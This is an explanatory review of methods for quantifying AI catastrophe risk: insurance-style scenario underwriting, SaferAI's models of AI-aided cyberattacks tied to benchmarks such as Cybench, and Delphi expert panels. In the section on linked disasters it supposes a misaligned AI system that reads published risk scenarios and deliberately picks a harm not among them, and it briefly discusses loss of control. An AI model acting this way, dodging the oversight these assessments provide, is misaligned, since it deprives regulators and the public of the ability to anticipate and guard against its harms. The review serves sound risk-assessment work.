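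Nobody can check the answers against actual catastrophes either. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants suggested partial substitutes, such as sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller varies each input to see how much the result changes. In the cloud example the result rises in proportion to λ, so sensitivity analysis would show that λ matters greatly but wouldn't help estimate its value.

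Step 3 of the cycle offers a better check, because the underwriters are already estimating the risk of things that do happen, such as ordinary cloud outages. Although the paper doesn't propose it, the agency could compare their estimates with what happens and mark down underwriters who habitually exaggerate. This would catch some bad estimators, but someone who is good at predicting twelve-hour outages may have no special skill at predicting nine-day ones.

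Even if the underwriters overstate the loss from every scenario tenfold, the ranking is still correct, which is enough for choosing between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about comparing risk models, arguing that agreement on which intervention works best may matter more for a decision than accurate totals. But if underwriters inflate the dramatic scenarios more than the dull ones, the ranking is wrong too.

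### Why keep the estimators independent?

The paper's main safeguard against exaggeration is having different people write the scenarios and estimate their losses. An underwriter with no stake in a scenario can judge that it might happen once in 100,000 years. The paper simply assumes this independence in its mathematics, but the argument for it is sensible.

In their essay, Carpenter and colleagues go further and argue that underwriting would restrain catastrophising about AI, because it puts less emphasis on the least plausible disasters. They cite the Treasury's exercise as a precedent, but it is a weak one because the Treasury has never asked insurers how plausible its scenarios are. An insurer that thinks the Ashburn attack is absurd must still report the full loss from it.

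There is also some doubt about whether insurers could estimate the losses. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a group of senior US officials, reported some time after 2006 that insurers, reinsurers and their customers were still unsure whether models could predict the frequency and severity of terrorist attacks. Nobody has shown that models would be better at predicting AI catastrophes.

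Separating the two tasks also doesn't make a detailed story less persuasive. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the psychologists wrote the scenarios and other people estimated the probabilities, as the paper recommends. The professional forecasters in Istanbul still rated the detailed version of a diplomatic crisis more than three times as probable as the outcome alone. They made a smaller error of the same kind about oil, giving a 30% fall in US consumption a 0.22% chance, and the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices a 0.36% chance.

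A cause or motive is particularly effective at making a story seem probable. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation to 171 students and asked them to rank several possible findings by probability. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the finding included a motive, that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. The second finding is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Yet by the paper's definition, a good narrative has this kind of material, with named actors whose actions lead from one event to the next.

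Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned that relying on them to assess probabilities "can be highly misleading". One way to heed that warning would be to give the full scenario only to the people who estimate losses, and have another group estimate the outcome's frequency from a one-line description. The two groups would then be separate from each other as well as from the author. This would be awkward where the frequency depends on details of the attack, but the agency could still compare the answers.

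Separating the two tasks also has a drawback. Jackson and colleagues say one weakness of current AI risk assessment is that scenario writers and statisticians often work separately. The statisticians then measure whatever they have data for, whether or not it matters to the scenario, and the writers produce scenarios that nobody can quantify.

The two positions are partly compatible. Underwriters need to be able to ask how many hospitals use the provider, and the author needs to answer. But the author should not see a draft estimate of once in 5,000 years and explain to the underwriters why it is too low. Carpenter and his co-authors note that the model includes no exchange between the two sides, so it gives no guidance on which exchanges to allow.

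### Anxious authors and anxious underwriters

The paper discusses exaggeration in a section on what it calls hyperanxiety. It defines a "red line event" as one whose expected loss is high enough to make a regulator ban or delay the use of AI, and examines what happens if fear alone raises an estimate to that level.

A frightening scenario can scare the underwriters into overestimating its losses. The analyst who ignores most scenarios may then do better, because with probability 1 − π this one never enters the analyst's estimate. Carpenter and his co-authors find that such false alarms are most likely in the early rounds. Suppose the regulator acts when the average estimate exceeds $3 billion a year, and the estimate is $1 billion in ordinary rounds but $10 billion in one round of panic. If the panic comes in round 2, the average is $5.5 billion and the regulator acts. If it comes in round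 10, after nine ordinary rounds, the average is $1.9 billion and the regulator doesn't act.

The protection in round 10 comes entirely from averaging, which is not always right. The agency should average ten scenarios if they are attempts to describe the same danger. If they are different disasters that could all happen, it should add their expected losses, because an average would understate the total tenfold. But if it adds three lightly altered versions of the cloud story, each with an expected loss of $1 billion, it will count a single $1 billion risk as $3 billion. The paper averages rounds within a category and adds the categories together, so the total depends heavily on where the agency draws the category boundaries, which the model takes as given.

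In the better case, the scenario's author is anxious and the underwriters are calm. The underwriters start from a frequency they have used before and lower it when the scenario becomes extreme. This case supports separating the two tasks, but the model assumes without explanation that underwriters will behave this way.

The underwriters would have to cut the frequency a great deal. At the original frequency of once in 50 years, a scenario with losses of $50 trillion would have an expected loss of $1 trillion a year. To bring that down to the $1 billion of the cloud attack, they would have to put the frequency at once in 50,000 years. At once in 5,000 years, the expected loss would be ten times that of the cloud attack. Nobody has evidence that could tell these two frequencies apart, so for the very largest disasters the result depends mostly on the underwriters' temperament.

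Carpenter and his co-authors sensibly caution regulators against choosing the strictest possible rule just because an exercise can end with the destruction of the world. They say a scenario that goes that far should also include how people would probably respond along the way.

### When another round is worth its cost

The model's stopping rule compares costs and benefits for one more round on the same category of risk. The agency should go ahead if

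cost of writing + cost of underwriting ≤ value of better estimates + value of new safeguards + option value.

"Better estimates" covers both the expected loss and the variance, each multiplied by a penalty for getting it wrong. Option value is the benefit of keeping future choices open.

Suppose, for illustration, that a round costs $5 million in total and that each dollar of overlooked expected loss leads to one cent of waste through bad decisions. A first scenario that reveals the missing $0.7 billion is worth $7 million, so the agency should pay for it. A second scenario in the same category that would improve the estimate by another $0.1 billion is worth $1 million. The agency should stop after the first unless it expects the second to suggest a safeguard or keep open an option worth at least $4 million.

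The exercise can continue after work on one category stops. Carpenter and his co-authors say the best policy may be to continue forever, as long as there are new kinds of disaster to imagine.

The rule is hard to apply because the agency must estimate what a round will discover before paying for it. According to the paper, the answer depends heavily on expectations about a disaster nobody has thought of yet. The rule also has the same problem as the formula for bias. Exaggerating risk makes further rounds look more worthwhile. For example, if the underwriters overstate frequencies tenfold, the first scenario appears to reveal $7 billion of overlooked losses and to be worth $70 million.

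The rule has a version for scenarios of different lengths. It assumes that the cost of writing a scenario rises with the logarithm of the number of events in it, so going from five events to ten raises the cost by only about a third. The extra detail makes the underwriters' loss estimates less noisy. Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that each new event might instead add more cost than the last, since it can interact with all the others. In the model, detail can only improve an estimate, but Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest that it raises the frequency people assign to a scenario. An agency that followed the formula would therefore probably write scenarios that are too long.

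### Linked disasters and limited imaginations

Assuming that disasters arrive independently is convenient but probably wrong. Carpenter and his co-authors expect real attacks to cluster after someone discovers a new technique, and they expect damage to power grids and transport to seriously affect financial markets.

Suppose cloud failures and power failures each happen once in 50 years. If they are independent, both will happen in the same year about once in 2,500 years. If half of all power failures result from a cloud failure, both will happen in the same year about once a century. The average yearly loss stays the same if the damage adds up, so Carpenter and his co-authors have a point when they say their main result survives. But the worst years become far more common, and an insurer or a government has to be able to pay for those years. The combined damage may also exceed the sum of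 the two, since a hospital that loses both power and records is in worse trouble than two hospitals that each lose one.

The model is also risk-neutral, so it treats a 1-in-50 chance of losing $50 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion, although most people who might have to pay the $50 billion would consider that chance worse.

A misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with those of the people overseeing it, could also break the assumption of random arrival. It might read the published scenarios and choose a harm that isn't among them. Carpenter and his co-authors suggest keeping some scenarios private for this reason, although in step 5 of their cycle the agency is supposed to publish its scenarios.

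Scenario writers are prone to availability bias, and they may also favour disasters that make a good story or belong to a field they know. The paper recommends varied teams and audits of how they come up with ideas. It also says that even biased speculation estimates risk better than none, as long as it keeps producing new scenarios. New scenarios do improve coverage, but they improve the estimate of total risk only if the underwriters estimate their losses reasonably well. A list consisting of one cyberattack with a greatly overestimated loss can give a worse total than an empty list.

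However varied the teams are, they will fail to imagine some disasters, and the model cannot estimate how much risk those disasters carry. Carpenter and his co-authors worry that an agency might underestimate this remaining risk because it has worked so hard on the scenarios it did imagine. Someone who has never written a scenario may assume that the unknown risk is very large, and could be closer to the truth.

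## Breaking scenarios into measurable steps: SaferAI's cyberattack models

Carpenter and his co-authors ask underwriters for a frequency and a loss, but don't explain how to estimate either for an event that has never happened. To make such estimates, SaferAI, a French non-profit, splits a scenario into steps that specialists can estimate one at a time, and ties those estimates to AI models' scores on standard tests. In December 2025 its researchers and several outside experts published nine models of AI-aided cyberattacks. The method is good at showing where people disagree, but its results are very uncertain and the tests it relies on soon go out of date.

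### Diagrams from engineering

Engineers in high-risk industries have built accident scenarios for decades, often with a few standard tools. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, discuss how to adapt these to AI. Take the cloud story again, in which criminals shut down a large provider for nine days:

- A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards to its causes. It reveals what has to go wrong together, here a successful attack and a failure of the backups.
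- An event tree starts from one trigger, such as the break-in, and branches each time a safeguard works or fails. It reveals the range of endings, from an attack stopped within the hour to the full nine days.
- A bow-tie diagram puts the critical moment in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. It reveals whether the provider has spent everything on keeping criminals out and nothing on recovery.
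- System-theoretic process analysis treats an accident as a failure of control, and looks for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances. It reveals disasters in which every part works as designed, such as an automatic security system that shuts down healthy regions after a false alarm.

SaferAI's models mostly use fault trees, whose arithmetic is simple. If an attacker must succeed at every step, the estimator multiplies the steps' probabilities. If either of two independent routes is enough, and one has a 30% chance of working and the other 20%, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%. If trying one route rules out the other, the attacker's best chance is 30%.

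### From a scenario to an expected loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the method in six steps in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They want AI rules to resemble those in aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. An AI test score can't be compared with a limit like that until someone translates the score into estimated harm.

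The researchers first choose the scenarios. They list types of attacker, target and attack, which for cybercrime gives about 560 combinations, and then discard nearly all of them. They prefer combinations that have been common in the past and in which they expect AI to make a difference.

In the second step, they split each scenario into four factors:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × loss per success.

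Multiplying the first three gives the frequency λ, and the last is the average severity ξ. To get the probability of success, the researchers list the stages an attack must pass through. They take these from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 broad aims, and generally leave out any stage where a failure would not defeat the whole attack. Experts then estimate the probability that each stage succeeds, assuming the one before it did.

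The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, using crime statistics, case studies and security companies' reports. Most of the figures come from years when few criminals used AI. An expert reviews each model. To test whether these reviews catch mistakes, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, who might have missed smaller errors.

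Next, the researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI models, to indicate how much AI could help. A suitable benchmark must have tasks relevant to the attack, be accepted by other researchers, and still be too hard for the best models. SaferAI considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Neither covers everything in the scenarios. For instance, the team linked ransom negotiations to Cybench, which includes cryptography puzzles but no tasks that involve persuading a victim to pay.

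In the fifth step, experts translate benchmark results into uplift. They estimate how likely a given stage of the attack is to succeed if the attackers have full use of an AI model and a particular task is the hardest that model can reliably solve. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Their answers form a curve that links benchmark results to probabilities, so when a new AI model comes out, somebody can look up its position on the curve without consulting the experts again.

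Finally, a program combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. Each expert has given a best guess and a range for every factor. The program picks an expert, draws a random value from each of that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times to show the spread of results.

### A simplified example

Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year at some kind of attack. Each attempt must pass three stages, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected loss is

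200 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) × $2 million = $40 million a year.

AI then lets the criminals work faster, which raises the number of attempts to 300, and improves their chances at the second stage to 0.6:

300 × (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5) × $2 million = $90 million a year.

Either change alone would raise the loss to $60 million. Together they add $50 million instead of $40 million, because the extra attempts are also more likely to succeed.

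The separate stages are useful to anyone choosing a defence, because the two totals alone are not enough to work out how much a defence would save. A product that cut the third stage from 0.5 to 0.3 would save $16 million a year before AI and $36 million a year afterwards, even though AI did not change that stage.

The example also shows why the simulation takes a whole set of answers from one expert at a time. Suppose one expert expects AI to have little effect (220 attempts and a probability of 0.45 at the second stage) and another expects a large effect (400 attempts and 0.8). Their expected losses are about $50 million and $160 million. Combining one expert's attempts with the other's probability would give $88 million or $90 million, which neither expert believes, and would make the two look closer to agreement than they are.

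### Nine attacks

SaferAI applied the method in a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which some later work cites as Barrett and others. In it, Murray, Quarks and colleagues model attackers ranging from a lone amateur to the best-resourced unit of a major state. They settled the list with four cybersecurity experts and included two pairs of small and large targets to see whether AI helps criminals move up to bigger victims.

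| Attacker | Target and aim | Expected loss with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Smaller firms, to divert payments | Up, by the largest ratio |
| One to three criminals | Organisations with private data, for extortion | Up |
| One to three criminals | Smaller firms, to steal and sell logins | Up |
| Gang of about ten | Banks and online companies, to block their services | Up |
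| Gang of about ten | Smaller firm, for ransom | Up |
| Gang of about ten | Large firm, for ransom | Down |
| State-level institution | Regional power company, to cause a blackout | Up |
| State-level institution | Power company covering several states, to cause a blackout | Up |
| Top unit of a major state | Weapons contractor, to steal designs | Down |

The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts with a track record in the field to estimate the uplift, and only nine agreed. They covered only the ransom attack on a smaller firm, and each made 50 estimates, for ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For the other eight attacks, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible ones. The team also used the language model to estimate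 the ransom attack, and the human experts' estimates of the rise in losses were much higher, sometimes more than ten times the model's.

This division of labour differs from the independence Carpenter and his co-authors recommend. For eight of the nine attacks, the same team wrote the scenario, set the figures without AI, chose the benchmark and wrote the instructions for the estimator.

### One attack in numbers

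The ransom attack on a smaller firm is the best documented of the nine. Without AI, the researchers assume ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year, a 6.4% chance of success and a loss of about $0.8 million per success. This gives

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

About a fifth of the loss per attack is ransom, averaged over victims who pay and victims who don't, and the rest is the cost of recovery. The researchers checked whether the ransom part was plausible. It implies that each gang earns about $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per member, before costs. If everyone committing this kind of crime earned about as much, ransoms worldwide would total roughly $600 million a year, not far from one estimate of $813 million for 2024.

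This check is useful, and many risk models have nothing like it. But it tests only the product of the factors. A model with five gangs making 400 attempts each would pass equally well, and so would one with twice as many attempts and half the success rate. The check also leaves out recovery costs, which are most of the loss.

Murray and colleagues then give estimates for the best AI available in late 2025 and for a future model that can solve all the benchmark tasks. The figures in this table come from the language model. Each entry is the most likely value, followed by a range that leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results.

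| Factor | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Expected loss per year | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The top of the first range for expected loss is about 200 times the bottom. The researchers measure uplift by comparing averages, and by that measure AI raises the loss. The most likely loss, $103 million, is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, and a minority of very large values makes the average much higher. The figure for a world without AI, $102 million, comes from multiplying best guesses, so the similarity between the two doesn't mean that AI makes no difference. For the same reason, the chance of success in the table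 can be lower than 6.4% without implying that AI makes gangs worse at their work.

These ranges express uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not the variation between good and bad years. A rare attack could therefore do $20 billion of damage even if the true average were $100 million. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates risks of this kind and suggest modelling them separately. This is an important limitation for anyone who wants to use the method for catastrophes.

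### What the nine models have in common

The researchers found no single factor behind the increase in risk. In some attacks AI mostly attracted more criminals, and in others it mostly improved their chances of success or increased the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. One reason in the language model's answers was that a gang making more attempts is also more likely to get caught.

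Little evidence suggested that AI would help ransomware gangs move from small firms to large ones. The evidence for power companies was mixed, with more attackers going after the large target but a smaller rise in successful attacks on it.

The two decreases in the last column of the first table look odd. One possible explanation, which appears in some of the language model's answers, is that AI tools would hinder very skilled attackers. But much of the decrease may come from how the estimates express uncertainty. Suppose that without AI, an attack has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $100 million, for an average of $10.9 million. If the estimate with AI is a narrow range around $1.5 million, the average drops by 86%, although nobody has given a reason why AI would prevent the most expensive attacks. Murray and colleagues found that the language model's ranges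 were often narrower and more symmetrical than the originals. They saw the same effect on individual factors in several of the other models, so some of the increases are probably too small.

The models also leave out defenders' responses to the new attacks and AI companies' safeguards against criminal use, both of which would reduce the risk. The researchers justify this by arguing that attackers tend to adopt new tools faster than defenders do and that determined people can still get around safeguards.

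Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the results more suitable for setting priorities. Even that requires some care, since ranking the nine attacks by uplift would put the two with falling losses last, partly because some ranges are wide.

A more basic limit is that the method scales up crimes that already happen. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the number of attackers without AI is zero, and multiplying that by any uplift still gives zero. Somebody then has to choose an absolute number with no history to start from. Of the nine attacks, the clearest example of a catastrophic scenario is the blackout across several states, in which the attacker aims to do billions of dollars of damage. The researchers had few past cases and no human panel for that scenario.

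### Extensions to biology and loss of control

Other researchers have already applied the method to the levels of AI ability at which companies promise stronger safeguards. These levels are hard to compare because each company words them differently, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to convert them all into expected harm.

For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between $100 billion and $1 trillion. They then consider a model that can carry out a complete attack by itself. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, they calculate that the company's controls would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what unrestricted public access would give them. This implies that unrestricted public access would add about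 $67 billion a year in harm, or about $13 billion if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year.

Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative. They took one set of probabilities from SaferAI's ransom model and used it for a different kind of attack. The $1 billion limit comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident, not to a year's total. Their conclusion that public release would exceed the limit seems fairly safe on their assumptions. They intend the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check safeguards against, and warn that it isn't evidence that any existing safeguard is good enough.

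They set up the same calculation for biological weapons but decided there was too little evidence to give a number. The exercise still produced a list of the missing evidence, which is better than a number that others would quote without the warnings.

Loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, is harder to fit into the method. SaferAI intends the method to cover it, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the step without AI works differently there. A world without AI has no loss of AI control to scale up. Anterola and colleagues faced a related difficulty with AI that automates AI research, which could make loss of control and several other dangers more likely. They gave up on expected harm in that case and proposed watching for a clear acceleration in AI progress.

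### Two other ways to build a pathway

SaferAI's way of choosing scenarios favours kinds of attack that have happened before. Murray and colleagues admit this and argue that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be right for cybercrime, but it is an awkward assumption to start from when assessing disasters without precedent.

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) start from the AI system instead. In their probabilistic risk assessment for AI, which Murray and colleagues summarise, an assessor asks what harm could come from each of the system's abilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its surroundings allow it to do. The assessor then traces how the harm might spread, using tools such as fault and event trees. This can reveal dangers that no criminal has yet thought of. Murray and colleagues object that it can also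 produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. That is a fair point, since their own approach began with 560 combinations for cybercrime alone.

The two methods also express probability differently. Wisakanto and colleagues multiply the chance that a dangerous ability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. With values of 80%, 10% and 5%, the result is 0.4%. They then place the scenario in a broad band of likelihood and another of severity, and combine the two in a matrix with ten levels of risk. Broad bands suit such uncertain estimates. If each band for yearly losses covered a factor of ten, the range for SaferAI's ransom attack would span four of them. But a defence that cut the loss by a third would often leave the scenario in the same band, so the matrix would help little in deciding whether to buy the defence.

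Ze Shen Chin's pathway modelling (2025) has no numbers. Chin first describes a risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, how far it reaches and whether it develops in a straight line. Chin then maps the steps from the source of the danger to the harm, and applies this method to loss of control as well as to weapons and cyberattacks. Such a map is quick to produce and does not imply that the probabilities are known. It would be enough for a group trying to find a missing safeguard, but a regulator could not use it to compare two risks. SaferAI's researchers could turn such a map into one of their own models if they could find steps in it that an expert can estimate.

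### Asking about the outcome directly

Splitting the scenario into steps may be unnecessary. An expert asked directly how many such attacks will succeed next year can use everything they know, including routes to success missing from the diagram. Murray and colleagues accept that breaking an event into parts forces the modeller to pick particular routes and miss others. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate different parts, and the combined answer may then describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

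Errors in the estimates can also compound. If the estimate for each of ten stages is 10% too high, the product is about 2.6 times the correct value.

Estimators also make errors if they judge each stage in isolation when the same skill helps with several, as in the cloud story. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and pass each of three stages 90% of the time, while the other half pass each stage only 10% of the time. The average pass rate at every stage is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives a 12.5% chance of passing them all. The true rate is (0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 36.5%, almost three times as high. SaferAI tells experts to assume that the earlier stages succeeded, which solves the problem only if they follow the instruction properly. The right answers here would be 50%, 82% and 89%, because most of the gangs that get past the first stage are skilled, but few people would arrive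 at those figures by intuition.

However, asking directly for the total doesn't show which defence to buy or which new test would be most informative. It is also hard to connect a benchmark score with the total. An expert can reasonably judge how a model that solves a certain puzzle would help with one stage of an attack, but would find it much harder to estimate the effect on worldwide losses.

Asking experts directly for a total is easier to justify for common crimes than for catastrophes. Someone who has followed ransom attacks for ten years has a feel for the yearly total that no diagram captures, but nobody has that feel for blackouts caused by AI-aided attacks. An expert asked for that number would probably work through the stages mentally anyway. SaferAI compromises by not splitting a stage into smaller steps when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how. It also doesn't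 ask about uplift for stages that already succeed at least 85% of the time, since AI could add little.

An assessor could also ask both questions and investigate any large gap between the answers. In time, events should show which approach works better for ordinary crime. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial rise in ransom attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues think security companies could see this rise in their data. But they admit that proving AI caused it would be hard, because AI models and criminals' habits are both changing quickly.

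### When AI outgrows the benchmark

The curve from test results to risk saves a lot of work until the best models can solve nearly all of the test, which happened quickly with Cybench. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the benchmark's tasks. In the autumn of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks that its developer tried. By July 2026, seven months after SaferAI published its nine cyberattack models, the top score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark as saturated.

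A saturated benchmark can't distinguish a model that barely solves the hardest task from one that solves it easily. SaferAI's curve would give both models the estimate for solving every task, which would be too low for the stronger one. This underestimate would grow as models improve, until someone replaces the benchmark.

BountyBench scores may instead understate what current models can do. Murray and colleagues used a result in which the best system found five of the flaws, and noted that the public ranking did not include newer models, so their estimate of current risk was probably too low. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues still listed a top score of no more than five out of 47 and kept the benchmark because it was unsaturated, but a low score is reassuring only if the best models have been tested recently.

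Anterola and colleagues chose as their main indicator a simulated company network in which an AI model must complete 32 steps to take control. In November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 failed to complete it in 15 tries. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 completed it in two out of ten tries, and an improved result for Claude Mythos Preview, released the same month, was six out of ten. These figures are rough because there were so few tries. Two out of ten, for example, is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. But results went from no completions to six in ten within about five months, so the test will probably need to be replaced soon.

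Results on this test also depend on how much computing the tester allows. Raising the limit tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Scores from different years are therefore comparable only if testers record the limit and keep it the same.

The experts' answers refer to particular benchmark tasks, so if the benchmark changes, they have to estimate every stage again. Murray and colleagues say that one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare mix of skills. Language models can redo the estimates with little human work, so anyone maintaining the risk models will be tempted to rely on the language models' estimates even where human experts would disagree.

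The crime figures also need updating. According to one security company's surveys, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. Gangs also change their methods, and SaferAI's researchers expect they will have to keep revising their models and eventually retire some.

Murray and colleagues suggest combining several benchmarks into a single measure of ability. If experts tied their estimates to this measure instead of to particular tasks, the maintainers could replace a saturated benchmark without asking them about every stage again. The maintainers would still have to test some AI models on both the old and new benchmarks, before the old one is saturated, to work out how the scores relate.

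## Panels of experts and of language models: the Delphi studies

SaferAI's models depend on specialists' estimates of numbers that nobody can look up. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is the best-established way to collect such estimates. In 2025 a panel of 272 experts used it to assign probabilities to 24 kinds of AI risk. In 2026 two computer scientists tested whether language models could replace the experts.

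### How a Delphi round works

1. The organisers send each expert a briefing with the evidence and the exact quantity to estimate.
2. Each expert answers alone and writes down the reasons.
3. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the answers and the main arguments.
4. Each expert revises the estimate or keeps it.
5. The facilitator repeats steps 3 and 4 until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out.

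Suppose four experts say that an attack like the one in the cloud story would happen once in 50 years, and a fifth says once in 500 years. In a meeting, the fifth might not speak up, especially if one of the others is famous. Anonymity should prevent that. Sharing reasons helps because the fifth may know about a backup system that the others have never heard of. Or the fifth may have thought the question was about month-long outages, in which case there was no real disagreement. Letting the experts revise their estimates allows them to act on what they learn without embarrassment.

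The estimates will also converge if the fifth expert gives in only because being the odd one out is uncomfortable, so agreement at the end is weak evidence that the panel is right.

The method is slow. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, say a typical three-round study takes three to four months. They also mention a famous study of five US nuclear plants that needed several hundred experts and took years.

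### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-round study that ran from September to November 2025. The study covered 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

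For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms. Two of the ten are easy to put in numbers:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
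| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

Experts estimated the risks under two conditions. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The next table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by late 2030 for four of the risks that experts rated most severe, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper states them.

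| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads to unsafe releases | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Mitigation lowered the expected severity of all 24, but each still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

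The largest reductions were for risks that started high, perhaps only because they had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigation short, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind. One panellist objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that people don't skimp on nuclear safety.

Unlike the Treasury's exercise, the study gives something close to a frequency. At a constant rate, a 21.5% chance over five years corresponds to about one catastrophe every 21 years, and a 10% chance to about one every 47 years. The study provides much less information about severity, because its top level has a lower limit but no upper limit.

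Combining the 18 probabilities into a total would be wrong. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn that the panel never estimated this combined chance and that the risks are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs in both of the top two rows.

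Individual comments are the only evidence of how opinions moved between rounds. After reading the others' reasons, one expert changed their rating of schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to groups of interacting AI systems. Another still rated regulators as "minimally responsible" for addressing fraud, arguing that judges aren't responsible for crimes. The study formally tested for consensus on vulnerability and responsibility, requiring, among other things, that 90% of answers fall within one point of the median. It had no such test for severity, where the experts differed most about how likely a catastrophe was.

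### A gap in the scale

The severity scale has no level for financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. In the pilot version, "catastrophic" began at $10 billion. Feedback from the six pilot testers suggested that this was too low, since some risks already cost more than that each year. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion. They decided that a sixth level would be too much work for the experts, but they could have closed the gap by extending "severe" to $100 billion.

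The cloud attack in the earlier examples, with its average loss of $50 billion, falls in this gap. One panellist asked which level to choose for such a loss. Experts had to round up or down, and rounding up added to the headline probability of catastrophe.

The higher threshold didn't fully solve the original problem. Some panellists apparently added up ordinary losses over the five years, so that $20 billion a year was enough to count as catastrophic. One wrote that AI-aided financial scams had already passed that level. To reach it, AI would need to account for only 4% of the $500 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues took as the cost of cybercrime. Another panellist pointed out that a million software engineers losing a year's pay of $100,000 each would also count, even if society as a whole was flourishing. These losses would be serious, but most readers who hear of a 20% chance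 of catastrophe will picture something else.

### Who joined and who left

Saeri and colleagues recruited participants by emailing people in a database of experts, and through nominations from other participants, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. Of the 826 people reached through the database and nominations, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so respondents presumably came through the form and the networks.

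People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who ignore it, and each participant rated the risks closest to their own work. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Nine participants worked at leading AI companies and 12 in government. The field is also small, and many of the paper's co-authors served on the panel. The co-authors include Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and Ze Shen Chin, whose methods appeared in the previous section. Agreement between the panel and SaferAI's models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

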